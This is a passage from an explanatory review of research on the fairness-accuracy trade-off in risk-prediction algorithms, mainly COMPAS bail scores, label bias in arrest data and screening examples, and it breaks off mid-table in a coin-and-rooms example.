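Only the 7% figure measures the effect of closing an error-rate gap. It means that for every 100 violent crimes by released defendants under the single threshold, there would be about 107 with equal false positive rates. The number of detainees is fixed, so each lower-risk person the court newly detains replaces a higher-risk person, who is released. The increase in violent crime might be different in a county willing to change the number of people it detains.

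Removing the gap completely raises overall error by 7%. Because the curve is convex, halving the gap should raise it by at most half as much, or about 3.5%.

The researchers did not report confidence intervals. Each test used only about 1,000 defendants, and the 100 splits reused the same 3,377 people, so averaging over them cannot show how much the estimate would change with a different set of defendants. The researchers also took recorded arrests at face value, which critics of such measurements dispute. The estimate is reasonable evidence that equal false positive rates would have had a real but moderate downside in Broward County, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

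### Other ways to narrow the gap

Adjusting thresholds does not change the model. Developers can instead build the fairness requirement into training, for example by adding a penalty for differences between groups and increasing it step by step to trace a curve of overall error against the gap. They can also alter the training data by changing how often each combination of group and outcome appears. Zeng and colleagues show that, with enough data, versions of all three methods can reach the same best classifier.

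In practice, some methods fall far short of the curve. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compares several of them on the COMPAS data, using a gap labelled EO, which usually refers to one or both error rates. An ordinary model was 68.1% accurate with a gap of 24 points. Constrained training reduced the gap to 15 points and accuracy to 67.4%. Two other methods reduced accuracy to about 60% and still left a gap of 20 points. Someone who had tried only one of those two would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy they had to give up to reduce the gap.

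Matsui Smola and Smola compared constrained training with their optimised thresholds on COMPAS. When the two methods predicted equally well, constrained training produced between 0.97 and 1.45 times as much inequality between the groups as the thresholds did, depending on how strict the constraint was. The margins of error were too wide to show that either method was better.

### Minimising the worst group's error

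Closing a gap can make one group worse off without helping anyone else. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) therefore propose minimizing the highest error rate of any group instead of the gap. Over many rounds, their algorithm trains a model and then gives more weight to the groups with the highest error. The final classifier picks one of these models at random for each decision.

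They tested this on 4,904 defendants in the COMPAS data, protecting groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. The comparison used overall error within each group, so false positives and false negatives counted equally.

| Method | Error rates across the groups |
|---|---|
| Minimise the worst group's error | About 29.5% to 32.5% |
| Make all groups' errors equal | About 38% to 39% |

Every group had a higher error rate when the rates were equalized, including the groups that had the highest error to begin with. But equalizing the rates did not have to raise them this much. Diana and colleagues point out that a designer could start from the minimax classifier and deliberately add mistakes for the better-off groups until every group's error was equal. Each group's error rate would then have been about 32.5%. Most of the extra error therefore seems to come from the limits of the particular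 models and algorithm. Even this method, though, would have raised error for the better-off groups without lowering it for the worst-off.

Minimising the highest false positive rate of any group is trivial, because a court can reduce it to zero by flagging nobody. Diana and colleagues set a limit on every group's false positive rate and looked for the lowest overall error within it. Without a limit, the highest false positive rate in any group was about 37%. A limit of 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and lowering the limit to zero raised the overall error to 44%.

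The researchers measured these COMPAS results on the same defendants they used to fit the models, so the results may be too optimistic. Limiting each group's false positive rate also differs from limiting the gap between groups. Two groups with false positive rates of 4% and 0% would meet a 5% limit, even though one group had all the false positives.

### When a smaller gap must cost something

A limit on the gap does not increase overall error if the most accurate rule already meets it. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that this is more likely when the information that predicts the outcome reveals little about group membership. If prior arrests predict reoffending and are also much more common in one group, even a mild limit may increase overall error.

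Once the limit changes decisions, Menon and Williamson's formula adds up the distance between risk and the original threshold for everyone whose decision changes. When both errors count equally, the number of extra errors is twice that sum. If raising group A's threshold changes the decision for 400 people whose risk is 10 points above 50%, it adds 2 × 400 × 0.1 = 80 errors. If lowering group B's threshold changes the decision for 300 people whose risk is 20 points below 50%, it adds 2 × 300 × 0.2 = 120. Menon and Williamson study gaps in the share of people flagged and in true positive rates, but this calculation applies to any change in decisions.

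Closing a gap of the same size can therefore add much more overall error in a county where nearly everyone's risk is clearly above or below the threshold than in one where many people's risks are close to it.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, ask when narrowing a gap must harm both groups. They measure the gap between the two groups' average losses, such as their overall error rates, and compare the rules that are best for each group. If each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule, they call the information group-balanced. Choosing among the efficient rules then only trades one group's accuracy against the other's, and raising both groups' errors is never justified, however much a person values equality.

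If the same group has the lower error under both rules, the information is group-skewed. This can happen when records are more informative about one group, as when hospitals keep better data on richer patients. Beyond some point, narrowing the gap then raises at least one group's error, and often both, without lowering either. Someone who cares enough about equality might accept that, but someone who cares only about accuracy would not.

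Groups A and B are skewed in this way. The 50% threshold is best for both, giving overall error rates of 29% in A and 23% in B. With separate thresholds or lotteries, a court could equalise these rates only by making 60 more mistakes in group B. With one threshold for everyone, it could narrow the gap only by flagging everyone with a risk of 30% or more, which would raise the error rates to 37% in A and 35% in B.

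Requiring both false positive rates and false negative rates to match is more demanding still. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a minimum level of error for any classifier that does this:

overall error ≥ m × (1 − s/d)

In this formula, d is the difference between the groups' base rates and s is the difference between the shares of each group that the classifier flags. The base rate for the whole population is p, and m is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

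The bound follows from how equal error rates affect the share of each group that is flagged. If a classifier catches the same share of offenders in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of harmless people, it will flag a larger share of the group with proportionally more offenders. This difference grows as the classifier becomes more accurate, so keeping the flagged shares similar requires a classifier that barely distinguishes offenders from harmless people.

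In the example, m is 0.44 and d is 0.22. Suppose a court wants both kinds of error rate to be equal across groups and the shares flagged to differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The minimum error is then 0.44 × (1 − 0.05/0.22), or 34%, which means 680 errors among the 2,000 people. If the shares had to be identical, the minimum would be 880 errors, the same as flagging nobody.

The bound is not always attainable. In the example, with no limit on the shares flagged, making both rates exactly equal results in at least 645 errors, while the formula gives a minimum of 613 for the same difference in shares. At 645 errors, both groups would have a false positive rate of 13.3% and a false negative rate of 56.4%.

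Matsui Smola and Smola also found that exact equality mainly limits the group whose behaviour is easier to predict. In the COMPAS data, the best threshold rule for one racial group caught offenders at a rate about 37 percentage points higher than the rate at which it flagged harmless people. For the other group, the difference was about 31 points. The best rule with equal error rates had a difference of 31 points in both groups, so the group that was harder to predict lost nothing on this measure.

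### Why small groups give unreliable gaps

A group's false positive rate is calculated only from its harmless people, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many of them are in the data. If the true rate is r and there are n harmless people, the standard error is the square root of r(1 − r)/n. If an analyst tests the 50% threshold on samples of 1,000 people each from groups A and B, her estimate of the false positive gap would be about 34 points, plus or minus 5. With only 100 people from each group, the margin would grow to plus or minus 17 points, and she could easily mistake a chance difference between two policies for a real reduction in the gap.

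Diana and colleagues prove a bound on how far error rates in the training data can differ from those in the wider population. The size of the smallest group largely determines how tight the bound is, so more data about a large group does little to improve it. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) also find that limited data can affect groups unequally, and work out how a designer should divide a sample between groups.

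Even COMPAS, one of the most studied datasets in the field, is small for this purpose. Matsui Smola and Smola used data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and chose rules with exactly equal error rates on the data used for fitting. Their test of those rules on other defendants was so imprecise that a rule with about 2.4 times as much inequality as their theory predicted would have passed.

Some newer methods report or reduce this uncertainty. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) puts confidence intervals around the whole trade-off curve, so an auditor can see whether a model is clearly worse than it could be. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the best possible curve from risk scores and group membership alone, much as the calculations for groups A and B do. Its estimates are stable even when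 the scores are somewhat noisy.

### Results from eight evaluations

Most studies of this trade-off use one dataset or a few familiar ones. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested one threshold-adjusting tool in eight evaluations drawn from seven data sources, including COMPAS, law school records, loans and health surveys. The main measure was the gap between groups in selection rates, not error rates. A selection rate is the share of a group that a model classes as positive, correctly or not.

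The tool narrowed the selection-rate gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points. In separate runs, Narla required equal error rates, and the tool narrowed the error-rate gap in 15 of 21 combinations of model and dataset.

Very small groups distorted some of these results. Narla measured each gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and the COMPAS test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The false positive rate of a group with only one harmless member must be either 0% or 100%. For one COMPAS model, the error-rate gap was 100 points with these groups and 30 points without them. After Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people, the tool narrowed the selection-rate gap in 13 of the 14 cases with large initial gaps.

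The remaining failure shows why thresholds should be chosen on data that wasn't used for training. The model predicting students' results was a random forest, a type that can almost memorise its training data. The selection-rate gap between male and female students grew from 24 to 36 points when thresholds were chosen on the training data, but fell to less than 1 point when they were chosen on held-back data.

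A smaller gap can also hide a large change in how a model treats everyone. One model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers almost three times as often as for the richest quarter. The tool made these rates nearly equal by raising them from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, though only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Lowering group B's threshold in the example works in much the same way.

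On the law school data, three models reduced the selection-rate gap by almost the same amount, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy while the others lost 15 and 16. On COMPAS, no model lost more than 3.5 points. These losses are hard to interpret because the tool added a fairness requirement and changed the objective at the same time. The original models used a standard 50% threshold, while the tool gave equal weight to accuracy among people with and without the outcome. Equal weighting can reduce ordinary accuracy by itself when one outcome is much more common. Separating the two effects would require testing each model with the new objective but no fairness requirement, which Narla did not do.

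## Testing whether the measured cost is real

A measured cost can be wrong for two reasons. The outcome label, which is the recorded event the data counts as a crime, may differ from the crimes a court wants to prevent. A better model may also have been possible, in which case part of the extra error was avoidable.

### When arrests are a poor record of crime

Recidivism models usually learn from arrests because nobody has a full record of offences. Suppose groups E and F each have 1,000 people, 500 with a 60% risk of offending and 500 with a 20% risk. Police patrol E's neighbourhoods heavily and arrest 90% of offenders in E, but only 40% of offenders in F. The riskier half therefore has a 54% risk of arrest in E and a 24% risk in F.

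A model that predicts arrest with a 50% threshold flags the riskier half of group E and nobody in group F. An adjusted model flags the riskier half of both groups.

| Model | Errors counted against arrests | Errors counted against offences | False positive rate on offences, E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts arrest | 480 | 700 | 33% and 0% |
| Adjusted | 740 | 600 | 33% and 33% |

An analyst who had only arrest records would report that fairness added 260 errors, when it actually removed 100.

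The adjustment helps here by flagging 500 more people in F, whose offences the police had mostly missed. It releases nobody in E, because the patrols there recorded real offences. Unrecorded crime in one group is a reason to raise that group's scores, but it justifies flagging fewer people in the other group only if the number of jail places is fixed. Arrests of innocent people, or arrests for conduct the court doesn't care about, are a more direct reason to lower a group's scores.

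Uneven policing also affects the information a model uses. If two people each have two past arrests, the one from a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences than the one from an area where police rarely patrol. Adding neighbourhood to a model can therefore improve its predictions of arrest while making its predictions of crime worse.

### A test on the COMPAS data

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that label bias undermines the usual claim that fairness reduces accuracy. They cite an estimate that Black people are 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. They reason that if arrests are this skewed, a model can get worse at predicting arrest without getting worse at predicting crime.

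The researchers trained a logistic regression model on 60,789 COMPAS records. These records do not show who was rearrested, so the model learned to reproduce COMPAS's own high or low ratings. The researchers then used a search method to produce a series of models with progressively smaller gaps between groups in the share of people flagged, and compared the usual model with the one that had the smallest gap.

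| Group | Accuracy of usual model | Accuracy of most equal model | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 76.0% | 52.5% | 31% |
| All other defendants | 81.9% | 78.2% | 5% |
| Hispanic defendants (separate comparison) | 77.4% | 60.3% | 22% |
| All non-Hispanic defendants | 81.1% | 77.8% | 4% |

These figures appear to measure agreement with COMPAS, so they provide little evidence about crime. To study reoffending, the researchers matched the predictions for 1,244 people to records of rearrest within two years.

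The resulting error counts are easy to misread because the article first defines a positive as a high-risk prediction, but its conclusion describes false positives as high-risk people wrongly rated low. Only the second definition fits the counts. It implies that 35% of the people were rearrested, close to the corrected figure of 36% for the whole dataset, and that Black defendants had the higher rearrest rate. Under the first definition, 65% would have been rearrested, and Black defendants would have had the lower rate.

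The table below shows the results with corrected labels. It includes a second experiment, in which the researchers required equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, known as equalised odds.

| | Usual model | Equal shares flagged | Usual model, second experiment | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly flagged | 63 | 2 | 96 | 27 |
| Black defendants rated low risk, then rearrested | 107 | 250 | 62 | 133 |
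| Others wrongly flagged | 27 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Others rated low risk, then rearrested | 124 | 171 | 89 | 128 |
| People flagged | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Total errors | 321 | 424 | 292 | 300 |

In the first experiment, the adjusted model equalised the shares by flagging almost nobody. Total errors rose by about a third, to slightly fewer than the 441 a court would have made by releasing everyone. The result is weak evidence of how much distributing errors more evenly raises total errors.

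The second experiment is better evidence that the increase in overall error can be small. The gap in false positive rates fell from 17 points to 5, and total errors rose by only 8. About half the people the model stopped flagging were later rearrested, so not flagging them produced about as many errors as flagging them. But the model did not achieve equalised odds, because a gap of 21 points in false negative rates remained. It also flagged half as many people, so the result depends heavily on how much weight each kind of error gets. The weighted total rises from 443 to 561 if missing an offender is twice as bad as a wrongful flag, but falls from 433 to 339 if a wrongful flag is twice as bad.

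### Can label bias make the cost disappear?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that extra errors measured against arrests may not be errors about who committed a crime. Their counts show how much bias in arrests this would require. In the first experiment, the adjusted model flagged 204 fewer Black defendants, 143 who were rearrested and 61 who were not. If both kinds of error count equally, releasing these people reduces errors about crime only if fewer than half of them offended. Even if none of the 61 had committed an offence that police missed, more than 41 of the 143 rearrested people would have to be innocent. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods does not show that they were, since a person caught because police patrol his street more often has still offended.

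Their stronger argument is that courts mainly want to prevent violence, while the rearrest records include minor offences. Many of the 143 may have done nothing violent. But then the usual model also wrongly flagged many people whom the table counts as correctly flagged. A county could predict violence directly or raise the threshold for everyone, but it would still need to test whether narrowing the gap increases overall error after that change.

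Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that COMPAS gives Black defendants scores 12 to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, and they suggest that this reflects bias in arrests. But they compare COMPAS scores between groups, not arrests with offences. They say they control for criminal history, yet the variables they list include no measure of it. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how large a correction should be, and they accept that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little.

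Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, goes further, arguing that biased labels rule out any general trade-off. He is right that accuracy on a biased label can differ from accuracy on the outcome that matters. This makes a measured cost uncertain, as the true cost could be smaller, larger or about the same. He also argues that fairness cannot conflict with accuracy when the definition of fairness includes accuracy, as equalised odds does. But equalised odds only requires error rates to be the same across groups, and they can be equally high. Equalising both error rates across groups A and B raised total errors from 520 to at least 645.

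### Arrests for violence

Police have less discretion over arrests for violence than over drug arrests, so many researchers regard arrests for violence as a fairer record of crime. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, compared 34,794 federal offenders' scores on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which is used for people on federal probation, with their new arrests for any crime and for violent crime. They found that a given score meant essentially the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white offenders. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference.

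This is evidence against the view that such scores exaggerate the risk of Black offenders, but only if arrests reflect offending equally well in both groups. Comparing scores with arrests cannot test that assumption, since scores that predict arrest in groups E and F would pass the same test perfectly. Criminal history includes earlier arrests, so past policing may have affected the scores too.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined the assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police reports of almost 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The reports include the offender's race even when police arrested nobody.

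| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Most of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 89% of people reported for simple assault were Black, and 26% of the assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57% were Black and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

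For these offences, label bias may run in the opposite direction from the bias in drug arrests. A model trained on arrests for violence could underestimate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants. In that case, lowering Black defendants' scores to correct for assumed over-arrest would make the predictions worse. Fogliato and colleagues warn that using rearrest data alone to reduce bias could increase the bias measured against actual reoffending.

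The police reports have serious gaps. Only about two in five violent crimes in 2019 were reported to police, according to a national victim survey, and the researchers could not identify wrongful arrests. When they adjusted for the details of each incident, the link between race and arrest changed direction depending on which crimes they included. But other research has found that the racial mix of violent offenders described in victim surveys, which include crimes not reported to police, roughly matches that of people arrested.

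Papers also disagree about what earlier studies found. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offence. Fogliato and colleagues report that Lantz and Wenger found arrests less likely overall when the offender was Black, and that Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested only when Black and white people had offended together.

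On this evidence, label bias is a strong objection to costs measured with drug arrests but a much weaker one to costs measured with arrests for violence. Label bias therefore gives little reason to dismiss the 2017 Broward County estimate, which used arrests for violence, though Florida was not among the 16 states.

### Whether a better model exists

Researchers can also overestimate the accuracy lost to fairness by comparing the wrong models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains model multiplicity, in which several models can predict about equally well but differ in other ways, including fairness. Two models with the same accuracy can also give opposite predictions for the same person.

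Suppose two models each make 300 errors among 1,000 people, who belong to two groups with 300 harmless members each. One model wrongly flags 90 harmless people in the first group and 30 in the second, while the other wrongly flags 60 in each. Each model also misses 180 offenders. Switching from the first model to the second would remove a gap of 20 percentage points in false positive rates without increasing the total number of errors.

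*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Emily Black and others, 2024) argues that such alternatives almost always exist and that developers should look for them. The scores for groups A and B were exact, so no other rule made as few errors as the 50% threshold. Real models, however, estimate risk from limited data, so different models make different mistakes. They can also treat people close to the threshold differently with little effect on accuracy.

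*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The paper develops a statistical test of the assumption that no such alternative exists. Because the data are limited, failing to reject that assumption does not prove it. Bail data make the problem harder because they do not record how detained people would have behaved if released.

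Searching through many models can also make the gap seem to shrink when it hasn't. In samples of 1,000 people each from groups A and B, the 34-point gap had a margin of error of about 5 points. If an analyst measured 100 models with that true gap, and the measurement errors were independent, the smallest estimate would be about 27 points. Choosing that model would appear to reduce the gap by 7 points, but its true gap would still be 34. The analyst needs to measure the chosen model again on people whose data weren't used in the search.

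It is also hard to know when to stop looking for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a way to certify that a developer has retrained a particular kind of model enough times. The certificate does not cover models that use different variables or assumptions, and the paper describes its procedure as one part of a larger search.

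### Four public programmes

The best-known evidence that the cost can be negligible comes from programmes that offer help. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied four settings in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people, properties or projects. Three came from partnerships with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a fundraising site.

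| Programme | What the model selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Properties likely to have serious safety violations | Richer and poorer areas |
| School support in El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
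| School fundraising in the United States | 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer and richer schools |

Accuracy here meant the share of those selected who turned out to need help. Fairness meant reaching the same share of those in need in each group, or equal false negative rates. The researchers used past data to choose a separate threshold for each group and tested the thresholds on later data, as an agency would have to do.

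Without adjustment, the models heavily favoured some groups. In Johnson County, the selected models identified people in need at a rate 40 to 100% higher among white people than among Black people. The adjustment almost eliminated this difference, and it changed accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings.

The researchers tried many model types and settings in the detailed Johnson County test, but none of the unadjusted models was fair. Searching for a fairer model would therefore have failed, and separate thresholds were necessary. Combining the best model for each group did not help either, and it was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of the population.

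Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell only slightly partly because the programmes were small. When a programme can help only a few of the people who need it, many people just below the cutoff are almost as likely to need help as those just above it. Suppose an agency removes 20 people with a 45% risk from a list of 500 and adds 20 people from another group with a 43% risk. On average it selects 0.4 fewer people who need help, which lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Groups A and B have no such close substitutes, so replacing people at 60% risk with people at 30% risk raised total errors from 520 to 625.

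These results may not apply to bail. The researchers did not test gaps in false positive rates, which they say are likely to matter more when a decision is punitive. They also expect larger trade-offs when a programme selects more people or predicts much better for one group than another. A change of 1 percentage point can still matter in a large programme. In El Salvador, it would mean 100 of the 10,000 students. The Johnson County model predicted jail bookings, so policing may have affected its labels too.

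### Better data

Giving a model more information can sometimes reduce both its errors and its unfairness. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied property tax assessments using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. Local officials tax each home based on their estimate of its value. They tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax.

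This happens largely because officials know too little about each home, which pulls their estimates towards the average. An assessor might value a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $300,000 home at $250,000. More detail about the homes moves each estimate towards the home's true price, improving both accuracy and fairness.

Smith and colleagues first compared models that used three property characteristics with models that used all available characteristics. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. They then added neighbourhood data from the census to models based on existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and the other 9 showed a trade-off.

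This is strong evidence that many counties could make their assessments both more accurate and fairer. It is weaker evidence about crime prediction, because fairness here meant taxing cheap and expensive homes at the same rate, not equalizing error rates between groups. The researchers note that studies of classification have often found real trade-offs. Sale prices are also a much better record of what homes are worth than arrests are of crime. Even with home values, accuracy can improve unfairly. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest, so appeals corrected errors mainly for owners of expensive homes.

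In crime prediction, the effect of better data on the gap depends on which group the data describe. Suppose the threshold stays at 50% and new information splits the 400 people in group A with a 60% risk into 200 with a 90% risk and 200 with a 30% risk. Or suppose it instead splits the 200 people in group B with a 60% risk into 100 with a 90% risk and 100 with a 30% risk.

| Information | Total errors | False positive rate, A and B | Gap |
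|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 520 | 48.9% and 14.9% | 34 points |
| Better information about group A | 440 | 17.8% and 14.9% | 3 points |
| Better information about group B | 480 | 48.9% and 4.5% | 44 points |

Better information about group A nearly closes the gap and removes 80 errors. Better information about group B also makes the classifier more accurate, but widens the gap by 10 points. A county that wants fewer errors and a smaller gap should therefore look first for data about the group with more false positives. If a gap remains after that, closing it may still add errors.

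### An identity linking accuracy and total unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove a general relationship between accuracy and fairness. It applies when scores are right for the population as a whole, so that 60% of all people with a score of 60% offend, even if the rate differs between groups. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the relationship is

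imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (a₁ − a₀)

Imbalance combines the difference between the two groups' average scores among people who offend with the same difference among people who don't. Miscalibration is the difference in actual offending rates between members of the two groups with the same score. Both are averages that give more weight to outcomes and scores where the groups overlap. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, which is 1 for an offence and 0 for none. Group A's share is a₁ among people who offend and a₀ among people who don't.

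In the original example, the mean squared error is 0.179. Group A makes up 62.5% of offenders and 40.2% of non-offenders, a difference of 0.223, so the right side is 0.179 × 0.223, or 0.040. The scores are exact, so miscalibration is zero and the whole total comes from imbalance. Non-offenders score 19 points higher on average in group A than in group B, which contributes 0.026, and offenders score 14 points higher, which contributes 0.014.

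Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget. Because a₁ and a₀ depend only on who offends, making the model more accurate always reduces the total. In tests on COMPAS and three other datasets, they found that methods designed to improve one kind of fairness tended to make another kind worse. When those methods also reduced accuracy, the total tended to rise.

Under the identity, a particular gap can grow even as accuracy improves. With better information about group B, the total falls from 0.040 to 0.038, but the difference in average scores among harmless people grows from 19 to 22 points, and the gap in false positive rates grows from 34 to 44. The total still falls because the difference in average scores among offenders shrinks from 14 points to 8.

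Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out. A model could score harmless people too high in one group and offenders too high in the other, and still have a total of zero. Elzayn and Goldin say that the identity does not make such offsets morally acceptable, and acknowledge that it can miss unfairness caused by badly measured outcomes. Someone who cares only about the gap in false positive rates could accept a larger total to narrow it, and the loss of accuracy would be real.

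### Checks before accepting either claim

Before accepting a claim that a fairness requirement raises overall error, or that it doesn't, an analyst should rebuild the error rates from the published counts. The base rate implied by those counts should match the known one. A mismatch reveals the reversed labels in the COMPAS experiment. The analyst should also check how many people each model flags. If the numbers differ, she should compare the adjusted model with a single threshold that flags the same number of people, to separate the effect of the fairness requirement from the effect of flagging fewer people.

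An adjusted model should be compared with the best unadjusted model available. In Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's experiments, two unadjusted models made 321 and 292 errors on test groups with identical numbers of people and rearrests. The equalised-odds model made 300, which is 21 fewer errors than the first unadjusted model but 8 more than the second.

A small difference also needs a margin of error. If the equalised-odds model changed only the 212 decisions implied by the drop in flags, the margin around the 8 extra errors would be about 29 either way. The data would be consistent with anything from 21 fewer errors to 37 more. Anyone who claims that equalising error rates doesn't reduce accuracy should show that the data rule out a loss large enough to matter.

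The analyst should work out how much bias in the outcome label would reverse the result, then look for evidence of bias that large. In group F, the riskier half had a 24% risk of arrest. Flagging them reduces errors about crime only if their real risk of offending is above 50%, which would mean that police catch fewer than 48% of the offenders among them. A victim survey might show whether that is plausible. She should repeat the calculation separately for violence and drug offences, since the bias may run in opposite directions.

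Finally, she should report both error-rate gaps. Before asking anyone to accept a higher error rate, she should also find out, where possible, whether more data about the group with more errors would narrow the gap.

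## Deciding whether unequal error rates matter in themselves

Suppose a court has made all these checks for groups A and B and found that the scores are exact, the outcome label records the crimes it cares about, and no better data exist. Suppose it also regards both errors as equally bad. Its 50% threshold still flags 48.9% of harmless people in group A and 14.9% in group B. The total of 520 errors already includes every harmless person the court detains and every offender it misses. The court must then decide whether the gap of 34 percentage points is a further wrong, and so a reason to accept more than 520 errors.

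Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes non-comparative from comparative fairness. A defendant who objects that courts should not jail harmless people is making a non-comparative complaint, because it does not depend on how anyone else fares. His complaint becomes comparative if he objects that the court jails harmless people in his group more often than in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some people understand algorithmic fairness as comparative. A gap in error rates between groups matters in itself only if the inequality is objectionable beyond the harm of the individual errors.

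### One standard for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel think unequal error rates don't matter in themselves. In their view, fairness concerns decisions at the margin, so the least risky person the court detains should be equally risky in every group. Groups A and B pass this test because that person has a 60% risk in both. As the infra-marginality argument holds, their error rates differ only because risk is spread differently within each group.

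They support it with a hypothetical change in policing. Prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws mainly against Black people, and courts release the new defendants because they are unlikely to be violent. In group A, police might arrest another 500 people with a 10% risk, 450 of whom would not offend. The group's false positive rate would fall from 220 out of 450 to 220 out of 900, or 24.4%, and the gap with group B would shrink from 34 points to less than 10. The same people would still be in jail, and 500 more would have an arrest record.

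Making predictions worse can also equalize error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel took their risk scores for Black defendants in Broward County, merged low-risk with high-risk people, and gave everyone in the merged group the group's average score. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance, so which Black defendants were detained depended mostly on luck rather than on how dangerous they were. At that point, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76% originally.

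Separate thresholds avoid that waste of information but have a different drawback. If the best single threshold in Broward County were 25%, equalizing false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures in reverse, but its explanation fits only this order.) The court would then jail white defendants whose detention does more harm than good. It would also release Black defendants whose detention would do more good than harm, and many of their victims would be Black. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that equal rates can harm both communities.

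There is a convincing case that a gap in error rates is poor evidence that officials used different standards. It is less clear that a single standard is enough for fairness. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of bias measure a departure from what is best for the decision-maker, such as maximum profit, and neglect the interests of disadvantaged groups. A court could apply one threshold consistently and still give too little weight to the harm that jail does in group A. But the court could correct that mistake by giving the harm more weight, without giving any weight to the gap itself.

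### Diabetes screening

The same problem arises in medicine. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used health survey data on 18,000 American adults to estimate the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They assumed that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%, and that below that level drawbacks such as lost working time outweigh the chance of an early diagnosis. A false negative is a person with diabetes whom the screening policy does not select.

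| Policy | Thresholds, White and Asian patients | False negative rates, White and Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 1.5% and 1.5% | 1.7% and under 0.1% |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% and 2.5% | 0.7% and 0.7% |

To equalise the rates, doctors would have to start screening White patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% and stop screening Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5%. Some of these White patients would get an earlier diagnosis, but on average they can expect more harm than good from the tests. The Asian patients would lose screening that they could have expected to benefit from. Both groups would therefore be worse off overall, and no one else would benefit.

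Bail differs from medical screening because a court jails one person to protect another, whereas the same patient bears the burden of both a needless test and a missed diagnosis. If the court raises group A's threshold to 70%, 400 people with a 60% risk stay out of jail, and nearly all of them would prefer that. The change harms group A only if we also count the victims of the additional crimes and assume that they belong to group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel make that assumption openly, and it is often roughly true of violent crime, but the screening example does not require it.

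### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a case in which nobody could suspect unfairness. Each person receives a coin and then goes to one of two rooms, both chosen at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

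| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
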